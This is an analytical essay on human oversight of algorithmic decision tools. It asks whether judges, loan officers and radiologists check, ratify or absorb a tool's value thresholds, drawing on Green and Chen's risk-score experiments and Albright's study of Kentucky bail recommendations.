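# Do human overseers check an AI's values or absorb them?

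## What checking, ratifying and absorbing mean

In human oversight of an algorithm, the algorithm proposes a decision and a person, the overseer, has the authority to accept, change or reject it. The overseer might be a judge setting bail or a caseworker deciding which reports of child neglect to investigate. Governments have come to rely on this arrangement. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe it or give guidance on it, generally in the hope that a person will catch the tool's mistakes. But repeatedly seeing the tool's output before deciding may change how overseers judge. An overseer whose own standards have drifted towards the tool's is badly placed to notice that the tool has the wrong aims.

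### One bail decision

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides, often within minutes, whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose the judge has the charge, the defendant's record, a risk score of 50% and a recommendation to detain. The risk score is an algorithm's estimate of the chance of misconduct, which here means missing a court date or committing a new offence after release. The score is only an estimate, so someone has to decide how much risk is too much before it can be turned into a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calls this step a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and points out that the same predictions are compatible with many different mappings. In the Kentucky bail reform that Albright studied, the legislature recommended lenient bail for every score below 14 on a 24-point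 scale, but it could have set the cut-off at 2 using the same predictions.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool used in dozens of US counties, keeps its scores separate from the policy for acting on them. The tool alone does not direct a judge to release or detain anyone, according to the *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts use the tool. Local policymakers write a separate grid that turns scores into levels of release. At the first courts to adopt the tool, the grid matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now urges courts not to put any detention recommendations in the grid, so the "detain" in this example is a simplification.

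The same guidance tells courts not to colour the high-risk boxes orange or red, because the colours can needlessly worry the people deciding. A judge can read a high number as advice to detain even when nobody has written that advice, so the line between a score and a recommendation is not perfectly clear. A score also involves value judgments, since somebody chose which outcome to predict. For an experiment in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen built a pretrial tool that counted a missed court date and a new arrest as the same bad outcome.

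A tool makes a factual error when its estimate is wrong, for example, when it gives a 50% risk to a group of defendants of whom only 20% would misbehave. Follow-up data can expose this error, at least for the defendants whom judges release. Value misalignment occurs when the tool pursues ends, or weighs harms, in a way that its users or the public do not intend. Suppose the scores are accurate, but whoever wrote the recommendations set the cut-off for detention at 40%, while the public would accept risks up to 60%. Outcome data would not reveal this misalignment, because half of the defendants scored at 50% would have misbehaved, as the tool predicted.

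With values, there may be no agreed right answer to compare against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring example from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024). The maker of a system that picks job interviewees promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system misses its maker's standard by one candidate. An overseer may accept these numbers but disagree with the standard and still call the process fair. European non-discrimination law, which has relied on context more than on statistics, does not bind the overseer to the maker's ratio.

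### Where the threshold comes from

A little algebra separates what a tool can change in the judge. Let *p* be the chance of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant, *R* the harm of a wrongful release, and *D* the harm of a needless detention. Release carries an expected harm of *pR*. Detention carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*D*, because it is needless only if the defendant would have behaved. A judge who wants the smaller expected harm detains when

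*pR* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* > *D*/(*D* + *R*).

The fraction on the right is the threshold, the estimated risk above which the judge acts. It depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so they can be measured in any common unit. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the same expression in an economic model of a judge advised by an algorithm.

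A judge for whom *D* = 3 and *R* = 2 considers a needless detention 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful release, and the threshold is 3/5, or 60%. The judge therefore releases the defendant at 50%. If the judge comes to see wrongful release as worse, so that *R* rises to 4.5, the threshold falls to 3/7.5, or 40%. The judge then detains the same defendant, although neither the defendant nor the estimate has changed.

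A tool could have led to that detention in other ways. It could have changed the judge's estimate of the risk. Suppose the judge would have put the risk at 50% unaided, but sees a score of 65% and accepts it. That is over the old threshold of 60%. If the score is accurate, the tool has worked as intended. Green and Chen document that advocates of risk assessments generally assume a tool changes only the estimate. Their own pretrial and loan experiment contradicted that assumption.

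The tool could instead have added a private penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess suppose that a judge faces an extra penalty, such as an audit or a public backlash, for releasing a defendant against a recommendation to detain and turning out to be wrong. If that penalty is 2.5, the judge's threshold becomes 3/(3 + 2 + 2.5), which is again 40%. This judge still thinks wrongful release is as harmful to the public as before, but decides every case like the judge whose *R* rose to 4.5. A recommendation can also reduce the private penalty. In Albright's account of the Kentucky reform, a recommendation of lenient bail protects judges from blame if a lenient decision ends badly.

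Finally, the judge may defer instead of comparing the estimate with the threshold. Deference is accepting a verdict because the adviser gave it, not because of the reasons for it. A judge who defers adopts the whole answer, "detain", without having to change either the estimate or the threshold. People routinely defer to doctors and mechanics, often sensibly, but deference is more awkward when the verdict contains a moral judgment that the law assigned to the person deferring.

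### Three ways to agree with a tool

Checking means judging a tool's output by a standard that the tool did not supply. If a judge's own threshold for detention is a 60% risk, and the tool recommends detaining a defendant whose risk is 50%, the judge releases the defendant. Checking also often ends in agreement. The same judge would detain a defendant whose risk is 70% with or without the tool.

Ratifying means approving the output without applying such a standard. The judge may be deferring to the output or may be short of time. If asked how much risk justifies jail, this judge might still say 60%, but they didn't use that threshold to make the decision.

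Absorbing means adopting the tool's standard as one's own, so that its output looks right. After a year of recommendations based on a 40% cut-off, the judge reads the file carefully, estimates the risk at 50%, decides that is too high and detains the defendant. The judge can be thoroughly conscientious and can give reasons for the decision.

Rules on oversight mostly aim to prevent ratifying. The UK's data protection regulator warns against a human who has merely "rubber-stamped" a decision, and Green found seven documents that ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green draws three requirements from these documents: overseers must be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. A judge who has absorbed the 40% threshold could meet all three. EDPS (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, instead calls oversight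 effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. That test comes closer to detecting absorption, but somebody still has to judge which outcomes are positive, and an overseer who has absorbed the tool's standard will judge them by that standard.

Automation bias, the best-known worry about human oversight, is the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available information shows it to be wrong. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured it in a flight simulator. Students performed monitoring tasks, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid gave six directives that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. Students with the aid also missed an average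 of 2.44 of the six real events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students who worked without an aid.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education and criminal justice. But awareness of the bias helps most when overseers have a gauge to look at, like Skitka's, which stayed accurate whatever the aid displayed. When a tool's cut-off is misaligned, the closest thing overseers have to a gauge is their own threshold, which exposure to the tool may have shifted.

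### Why agreement rates mislead

How often people agree with a tool is a poor measure of how well they oversee it. Suppose again that the tool's cut-off is 40% when it should be 60%, and that five of the next hundred defendants fall between the two. A judge who checks every case against 60% overrides five recommendations (an override is a decision that departs from the tool's) and agrees with the other ninety-five. Judges who ratify or absorb agree with all hundred. An auditor who saw 95% agreement might well suspect the first judge of approving recommendations without checking them, even though that judge was the only one to catch the five misaligned recommendations. Had the tool's cut-off been 60%, all of the judges would have agreed with it every time.

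*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that counting agreement as reliance does not separate people who follow the AI from people whose own judgment happened to match. A common remedy is to ask people for a decision before showing them the advice, and then to look only at cases where their decision differs from it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this, and computes separately how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was correct and when it was incorrect. The method works well for a single session, but it would miss absorbing. A judge who has already taken on the tool's threshold agrees with it before seeing its advice, so those cases drop out of the count.

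A better measure is discernment, the override rate for misaligned outputs minus the override rate for sound ones. An overseer who rejects 30% of each kind scores zero, the same as one who rejects nothing. Langer and colleagues similarly treat oversight as a signal detection problem, separating the ability to tell two kinds of event apart from the readiness to raise an alarm.

In an experiment on factual errors, people shown more detail agreed with an AI more often but got little better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. From the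 plainest display to the richest, agreement with the AI rose from 64.9% to 74.1%. Overrides of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, and overrides of right advice fell from 32.2% to 22.6%. Discernment, the gap between those two rates, barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. People made more correct decisions with the richer display, but mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Overriding the AI was not proof of good checking either, since across the whole experiment people rejected right advice more than twice as many times as wrong advice.

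### Evidence that could tell them apart

A single decision will almost never show whether an overseer is checking an AI's values or absorbing them. Laux and Ruschemeier make the same point about proving automation bias in court, where a case may depend on one decision, while psychologists need many to identify the bias. Three comparisons across many decisions help.

The most basic test is to compare decisions at equal risk estimates. Green and Chen write that a score can change decisions in two "superficially indistinguishable" ways, by changing how risky people think a defendant is or by changing what they do about a given risk. If judges with the tool detain defendants they rate at 50% risk, and judges without it release defendants they rate the same, the threshold for detention has moved. Courts do not record what risk a judge had in mind, and asking judges draws their attention to risk.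 Green and Chen avoided this problem by having some participants estimate risk and others make decisions. The comparison rules out a new estimate as the explanation, but it does not show whether the judge has reweighed the harms, fears blame or is following the recommendation.

Taking the tool away helps distinguish these explanations. A judge who was ratifying has to apply some standard again, presumably the old one, and a judge who feared going against a recommendation no longer has one to go against. Both should move back towards a threshold of 60%, while a judge who has absorbed the tool's threshold should stay near 40%. The judges' risk estimates need to be tracked here as well, since judges may have learned from the tool which defendants are risky, and they can retain that knowledge without their values having changed. Some results will be hard to classify. For example, a threshold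 that drops only while a score is on the screen might reflect a real but temporary change in how the judge weighs the harms.

In the third comparison, the same overseers get both sound and misaligned tools. With an intended threshold of 60%, the judges should decide the case of the defendant at 50% as follows.

| Judge | Misaligned tool recommends detention | No tool | Sound tool recommends release |
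|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Releases | Releases | Releases |
| Ratifying | Detains | Releases | Releases |
| Absorbing | Detains | Detains | Detains |

The last column matters most. While the misaligned tool is the only one in use, ratifying and absorbing both produce a discernment of zero. Once a sound tool replaces it, a judge who has absorbed the old threshold starts overriding good recommendations, and discernment across the two tools turns negative. A judge who fears blame will usually show the same pattern as one who ratifies, and distinguishing them requires changing who is held responsible for mistakes.

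This assumes that someone other than the overseer can say which tool is sound. The experimenter decides that in a laboratory, but the question is much harder to settle in a courtroom because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, the outcome of a legal procedure can only be tested through another one.

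## How a risk score changes the weight given to risk

The 2021 experiment by Green and Chen is still the most direct test of whether a risk score changes people's threshold for acting as well as their estimate of the risk. Their tools displayed a percentage but didn't suggest a decision, so participants had no cut-off to copy. If their thresholds moved anyway, seeing a number was enough to change how they weighed risk against a defendant's liberty or a household's need for a loan.

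### Why some people predicted and others decided

Over two weeks in May 2020, Green and Chen recruited 2,685 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept the 2,140 who finished and passed the comprehension and attention checks. Of these, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Green and Chen knew of no government that uses risk scores for such loans, but the two decisions have a similar structure. A government lender wants to avoid defaults but also to help low-income households that cannot get an affordable loan from a bank. A tutorial explained the considerations on both sides before anyone started.

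The researchers trained the pretrial tool on the records of 47,141 felony defendants and the loan tool on 45,218 loans from the company Lending Club. Neither was especially accurate. The pretrial tool would rate a defendant who went on to misbehave as riskier than one who did not about 67% of the time, which is typical of the tools that courts use. The equivalent figure for the loan tool was 69%. Participants saw the scores in steps of ten points.

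Each participant read short profiles drawn from a pool of 300 real cases. Half of the participants also saw the tool's score. Separately, Green and Chen assigned about three-quarters of the participants to make decisions (detain or release, reject or approve) on 30 cases, and the rest to estimate the risk in 40 cases. Those estimating risk could earn up to $1 on top of the $3 fee, under a scoring rule that paid best when they reported their true beliefs.

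The experiment needed both groups because decisions alone are not enough to tell whether people changed their estimate of the risk or the threshold they apply to it. Asking the deciders to also write down a percentage for every defendant would have drawn their attention to risk, even in the control group, making it useless as a control.

Green and Chen instead estimated the deciders' perceived risk from other people's predictions. For each defendant, they averaged the predictions of the people who had seen the score and treated that average as the risk perceived by the deciders who had seen it. They did the same for the predictors and deciders who had not seen the score. Each average came from about 18 predictions.

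They then fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* + *br* + *s*(*c* + *dr*).

Here *P* is the chance that a participant detains the defendant (or rejects the applicant), *r* is the perceived risk in units of ten points, and *s* is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 otherwise. The full version also adjusts for differences between participants, between cases, and between early and late decisions. Without the score, *a* sets the level of the curve and *b* sets how steeply it rises with perceived risk. If the score changes only people's estimates of risk, it moves them along the same curve, and *c* and *d* should both be zero. A positive *c* means that participants who saw the score were harsher at every level of risk, and a positive *d* means that their decisions depended more strongly on risk.

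### Different decisions at the same perceived risk

The risk score made the predictors more accurate in both settings. Their average risk estimate for defendants hardly changed, going from 40.6% to 38.9%. For loan applicants, the average fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, and the estimate dropped for 92.3% of applicants.

Rejections went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change small enough to be chance, even though applicants looked so much safer that rejections should have fallen sharply. Detentions fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%.

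The regression turns these figures into two curves for each setting. The table gives the chance of a harsh decision at four levels of perceived risk.

| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, with score | Loan rejection, no score | Loan rejection, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
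| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the pretrial setting, the score made the curve steeper. Each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Participants who saw the score were more lenient towards defendants they presumably thought safe, and harsher towards those they thought dangerous. In the loan setting, the slope barely changed, but the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at any level of perceived risk.

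These are different kinds of change, and only the loan result looks like a new threshold. Take the threshold to be the perceived risk at which a typical participant is equally likely to go either way. In the pretrial setting the coefficients put it at about 46% without the score and 45% with it, which is practically no movement. In the loan setting it falls from about 69% to about 53%. By the rule that sets the threshold from the ratio of the two harms, a participant who had regarded a needless rejection as more than twice as bad as a default now regarded the two as nearly equal. (Both loan figures lie above almost all the estimates that participants actually made, so they rely on the curve keeping its shape.)

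Green and Chen simulated how the new curves would affect several thousand other cases. For loans, the better estimates alone would have cut the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%. Adding the change in the curve brought it to 23.2%, so they attribute 8.3 percentage points of rejections to the change in how people weighed risk. For defendants, the better estimates alone made little difference, while the steeper curve reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, widening the gap from 5.6 points to 7.5. Participants perceived Black defendants as riskier on average, so fewer Black defendants benefited from the extra leniency at low risk and more faced the extra severity at high risk.

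### Whether estimates merely became more alike

All of this depends on using the average estimate in place of each decider's own. Predictions for the same case had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a defendant with an average estimate of 40% would have seemed like a 20% risk to many people and a 60% risk to many others. Deciders presumably act on their own estimates without knowing the average. If a shared score pulls those estimates closer together, decisions will follow the average more closely, and the curve will get steeper even if no one changes their threshold.

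Suppose that every participant detains anyone they rate above 45%, and that their estimates for each defendant follow a bell curve. If a defendant's average estimate is 30% and the standard deviation is 30 points, 31% of participants will detain. If the standard deviation shrinks to 21 points, only 24% will, because fewer estimates are more than 15 points above the average. For a defendant with an average estimate of 60%, the same narrowing raises detention from 69% to 76%. In Green and Chen's fitted curves, detention falls from 28% to 22% for the first defendant and rises from 70% to 79% for the second, so the example reproduces most of their result without changing the threshold.

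The slopes of the two pretrial curves imply the spreads of 30 and 21 points in this example. Some of that scatter must come from other sources, such as careless clicking. If those sources stayed constant, the standard deviation of the estimates would have had to fall from about 27 points to about 16. That big drop is compatible with the 22 points that Green and Chen report, because their figure averages over people who saw the score and people who did not. But this calculation understates what the explanation requires, because the regression already adjusts for participants who are harsh across the board. That adjustment would absorb some of the disagreement between people who always guess high and people who always guess low. The raw predictions from the experiment could settle the matter by showing directly how much the score reduced disagreement.

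Economists have modelled a similar process in child protection. *Better Together?* (2025), which reports a field experiment with an algorithmic support tool, models workers who see a noisy signal of the danger to a child and investigate when the danger looks serious enough. In the model, the tool makes the signal less noisy, so workers assess risk better and make better decisions, even if their aims stay the same.

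Green and Chen consider a related objection in their appendix, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They answer that participants did not report feeling more confident. But estimates can converge without anyone feeling more confident, so the survey does not test this version of the objection. They also argue that even if the objection were right, it would make little practical difference, because perceived risk would still have become a stronger influence on who goes to jail. That is a fair point about jail, but the difference matters a lot for oversight, because a judge whose estimates have become less erratic still has their own standard for checking the tool.

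Convergence in people's risk estimates cannot explain the loan result. Nearly all applicants had an average perceived risk well below the threshold, so most rejections would have come from people with unusually high estimates. Convergence would leave fewer such people, so rejections at a given average risk should have fallen. Instead, they more than doubled at a perceived risk of 30%.

### Whether the deciders took in the score

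The loan result has a different weakness, which is that the deciders may never have lowered their estimates as much as the predictors did. The predictors had to give a number, could earn money for accuracy, and had another number to refer to, while the deciders had to say yes or no and could consider the score as much or as little as they liked.

If deciders had ignored the score completely, their rejection rate would have stayed at about 22%, which is very nearly what happened. The regression would still have used the predictors' new average estimate of 24.3% as the deciders' own. The mismatch between that new estimate and the unchanged rejection rate would then have appeared as a greater aversion to risk.

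Green and Chen reply that the score would have had to push deciders and predictors in opposite directions. They report that almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell had a higher rejection rate when deciders could see the score. But each applicant received only about 41 decisions with the score and 41 without, so chance alone would typically throw off the difference between the two rejection rates by about nine percentage points. Even if the score had no effect on any decision, roughly half of the applicants would have had a higher rejection rate with it, so this result is not evidence against the idea that deciders ignored the score.

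Another of their results is better evidence. For every ten points that an applicant's perceived risk fell, the rejection rate was 4.2 points lower than it would otherwise have been, so deciders were using the score to some extent. But the same fitted line implies that the rejection rate would have risen by about 7 points for an applicant whose perceived risk had not changed. If deciders had only moved part of the way towards the predictors' new estimates, that applicant's rejection rate should not have changed.

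This makes a real shift in weighing more likely, but the deciders may instead have used the scores to rank applicants without accepting that defaults were rarer than they had thought. An applicant with a score of 40% stands out when most of the others have 10% or 20%. Deciders who reasoned this way would reject more of the high scorers and fewer of the low scorers, and their overall rejection rate would stay about the same, which also fits the data. They would then have used only some of the information in the score, without changing their view of how bad a default is.

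Other research gives some reason to suspect that people use risk scores less than they could. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked laypeople to predict whether offenders would be rearrested. Participants did not anchor on the tool's predictions, and they spent less than ten seconds on most cases. They also often predicted a rearrest when they put its likelihood well below 50%. This is a problem for anyone who infers people's values from their yes-or-no answers, because the mismatch arose even though the question was purely factual.

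There is good evidence that risk scores influence people's estimates. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*) found that almost every way of presenting a score made laypeople's predictions more accurate. But the participants could not judge how accurate the score was, and did not rely on it more when it performed better. They only made predictions, so the experiment does not show how much a score influences people who make decisions.

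None of these doubts changes the practical finding that a tool which made one group's predictions much more accurate did not lead another group to approve more loans. An agency that bought the tool expecting to lend more would have been disappointed, whether its staff became more averse to risk or merely discounted good news about risk.

### What participants said about their own priorities

After making their decisions, participants divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much a judge or loan officer should value each. In the loan setting, people who had seen the score gave an average of 39.3 points to the applicant's likelihood of repaying, compared with 41.0 among those who had not. They gave 22.6 points to equity, compared with 21.5. In the pretrial setting, people who had seen the score gave 29.9 points to preventing crime by holding the defendant, compared with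 30.9 among those who had not. None of these differences was statistically significant. On another survey question, people who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, and that difference was significant in both settings.

Green and Chen conclude that participants did not notice that the score had changed how they weighed risk. If so, asking overseers whether a tool has influenced their values would be a poor safeguard. But we would expect the same answers if the participants' values had not changed and the curves had shifted for one of the reasons above. Either way, this was not absorption in the full sense, because the tool had no standard to absorb, and the participants' stated priorities leaned, if anything, away from risk.

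In the appendix, Green and Chen consider two further explanations. One is that the score added random noise to people's decisions. They rule this out convincingly, because detentions fell by more than chance would explain and decisions tracked the changes in perceived risk. The other is that the score changed participants' view of something besides risk, such as the good that a loan would do. Someone who learns that an applicant is low-risk might suppose that a bank would lend the money anyway. Green and Chen think it unlikely that such effects could cancel a 14-point fall in perceived risk. They are probably right, but they did not ask participants how much good each loan would do.

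The experiment also cannot show whether any change would have lasted. Participants who saw scores saw them on every case and finished in about 19 minutes. Nobody removed the score to test whether the old curve would return.

### Judges and law students

Two earlier experiments used people with legal training. In one, *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020), 340 judges with sentencing experience read a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence and could choose probation, jail or prison. Each judge read one of four versions, which differed only in whether the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and in whether the file included risk assessment information.

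The risk information changed which defendant the judges were more likely to incarcerate. According to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which summarises the study, the chance of incarceration without the risk information was 45.8% for the poorer man and 59.5% for the richer one. With it, the poorer man's chance rose about 15 points to 61.2%, and the richer man's fell about 15 points to 44.4%.

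Skeem and her colleagues suggest that poverty can make a defendant seem both less to blame for a past crime and more likely to commit another. A judge thinking mainly about blame will therefore go easier on the labourer, while a judge thinking mainly about risk will go easier on the technician. If the assessment turned the judges' attention from blame to risk, that would explain the reversal even if their opinion of each man's chances of reoffending stayed the same. In that case, the assessment would have changed how real judges weighed risk against blame.

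But the researchers also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read the same score as a sign of much higher risk in the poorer man. That would be a change in how they estimated risk. A judge who now thought the labourer had a 60% chance of reoffending and the technician a 30% chance could reach the new sentences while weighing risk and blame as before. The experiment measured sentences but not how likely the judges thought either man was to reoffend, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

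The experiment was also designed to make any effect easier to detect. The researchers chose a borderline case, in which the law allowed either probation or incarceration, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where the file is fuller and the parties are present. Each judge sentenced one defendant, and the result covers only one drug offence, with a moderate-to-high risk of reoffending.

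The other experiment, by the legal scholar Sonja Starr, is older and smaller. In Green and Chen's account, 83 law students passed simulated sentences, and a risk assessment led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. The students may have begun to care more about risk, or they may just as easily have learned which defendant was riskier, since anyone who gives risk any weight would then adjust both sentences in these directions. Like the judges, the students gave no separate estimates of risk.

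### The search for a professional replication

Before the main experiment, Green and Chen ran the same study of pretrial decisions twice, with 240 people in December 2019 and 250 in May 2020, mainly to check that the pandemic had not changed how participants behaved. Detention rates for the same 100 defendants correlated at 0.97 between the two runs. This suggests the data are reliable, but both runs have the same gap between predictors and deciders.

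No published study seems to have repeated the design with judges or loan officers. The closest test with professionals comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists stated a probability and, unless they had definitely ruled it out, said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. Green and Chen avoided asking the same people for both judgments for fear of priming them. The worry is smaller here, because radiologists already judge how likely a finding is and report it as part of their job.

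When the same person gives both answers, a researcher can compare follow-up decisions made with and without the AI at the same stated probability, and doesn't need anyone else's estimates. Agarwal and colleagues used the paired answers to work out how the radiologists weighed the two possible errors. The median radiologist acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed abnormality, which by the usual rule means recommending follow-up at any probability above about 33%.

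Their main findings are about estimates, but they bear on the doubt about Green and Chen's deciders. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by only 18.3%. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, where an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. If professionals who must state a probability move this little, laypeople who only have to say yes or no may well move less. On the other hand, the researchers paid a random subset of the radiologists for accuracy, and the payment made no significant difference to how the AI affected them. So Green and Chen's $1 bonus is probably not what set their predictors apart, though being asked for a number could be.

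Research on working judges has mostly found small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence on risk tools in criminal justice in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges with access to the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations 70% of the time but made mistakes about reoffending at about the same rate as judges without it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, reports a similar pattern across earlier field studies, including one in Virginia where judges used sentencing scores less over time.

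A null result in judges' decisions does not prove that the score left their thresholds unchanged, although the simplest reading is that they mostly carried on as before. If a score makes defendants look safer and also makes judges less willing to tolerate risk, the two effects can cancel out in the detention rate. In Green and Chen's loan setting, too, the rejection rate barely changed, even though perceived risk fell by 14 points among the people who were asked about it. A field trial that recorded only approvals and rejections would have shown no effect. To rule out such cancellation, a trial would have to record the judges' own risk estimates for at least a random sample of cases, and do so after they had ruled so that the question could not influence the decision.

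## How a recommendation changes who is blamed for a mistake

The participants in Green and Chen's experiment had nothing to lose if a defendant they released went on to commit a crime, but a judge might lose an election over it. The judge therefore has a reason to care what the tool advised, even if they learned nothing about the defendant from it, because they can cite the advice in their defense if the decision goes wrong.

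If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but nobody finds out if the judge jails someone who would have behaved, because that defendant never had the chance to misbehave. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, suggests that this imbalance may push decision-makers towards harshness.

In *I Set a Defendant Free and Got Blamed When He Raped Someone*, Kessler (2017) describes a public mistake from the point of view of the Superior Court judge who made it. Kessler complained to a newspaper reporter that her article blamed the judge for the new crime and never described the law, which presumed that defendants would go free before trial.

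A recommendation to release gives the judge a defence in advance if the decision turns out to be a mistake. Albright cites a report that during recent attempts at bail reform, New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Officials who go against a harsh recommendation can face more blame. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a defendant who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment.

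### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Kentucky is a good place to look for this effect because its judges had risk scores before they had recommendations. Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013. Within a day of a defendant's arrival at jail, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge took a few minutes to choose between money bail, which the defendant must post to leave jail, and lenient bail, which requires no money.

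The officer added up points for the answers to twelve yes-or-no questions to get a risk score from 0 to 24. A pending case, for example, added seven points, and having no verified local address added two. Judges heard only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

In June 2011, a new state law recommended lenient bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, so the law recommended lenient bail far more often than judges had been granting it, which was in only 32% of all cases.

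Albright compares two theories of what the recommendations would do. In the conventional theory, a recommendation affects decisions only by giving the judge information about risk. Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels, so this theory predicts no change. In the blame theory, a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for some mistakes. If a defendant on lenient bail commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended lenient bail. This theory predicts more lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones.

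### What changed in the judges' decisions

In the first analysis, Albright took the change in lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracted the change for high-risk ones, a design called difference-in-differences. The subtraction was meant to remove any general shift toward leniency among Kentucky's judges, which should have helped high-risk defendants too. The remaining increase was about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, or roughly 50%. It appeared as soon as the law took effect, and at every score from 0 to 13.

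The other design uses only cases near the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is hardly less risky than one with 14, but after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 came with a recommendation. Lenient bail was then 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation cannot explain that whole gap, because defendants just above the cut-off were also labeled "high risk" and were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Defendants with 14 points received lenient bail 16% of the time, so this is an increase of about 40%.

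The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of the increase could have come from judges who were hearing the levels for the first time. Albright estimated how common this was from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for these marginal cases.

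This range is uncertain, partly because the data from before the law cover less than three months, which makes the estimates for that period noisy. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about zero.

Albright also runs a check that does not depend on the 80% figure. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour (a minor offence) and a defendant with a score of zero, who had no convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates. A judge can see that such a defendant is low-risk without the score. The rate of lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

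### How far the results support the blame theory

These results are strong evidence that the recommendations did more than inform judges about risk. They are weaker evidence about blame, because Albright's two theories do not cover every possibility. Judges may have thought that following the legislature's advice was part of their job. Giving a reason for an override also took a little effort, which may have discouraged overrides on a call that lasted only minutes.

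The judges may even have changed their minds about bail. A judge who has come to think worse of jail can make the same choices as one who has come to fear blame less. Albright's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a decision can hurt a judge only by damaging the judge's reputation.

The results for defendants with no risk factors also don't quite fit the blame theory. A first-time misdemeanour defendant is unlikely to make front-page news, so judges risked little blame even without the recommendation. Yet lenient bail rose by about as many percentage points for this group as for low- and moderate-risk defendants overall. That increase could be explained at least as well by judges obeying the legislature as by judges avoiding blame.

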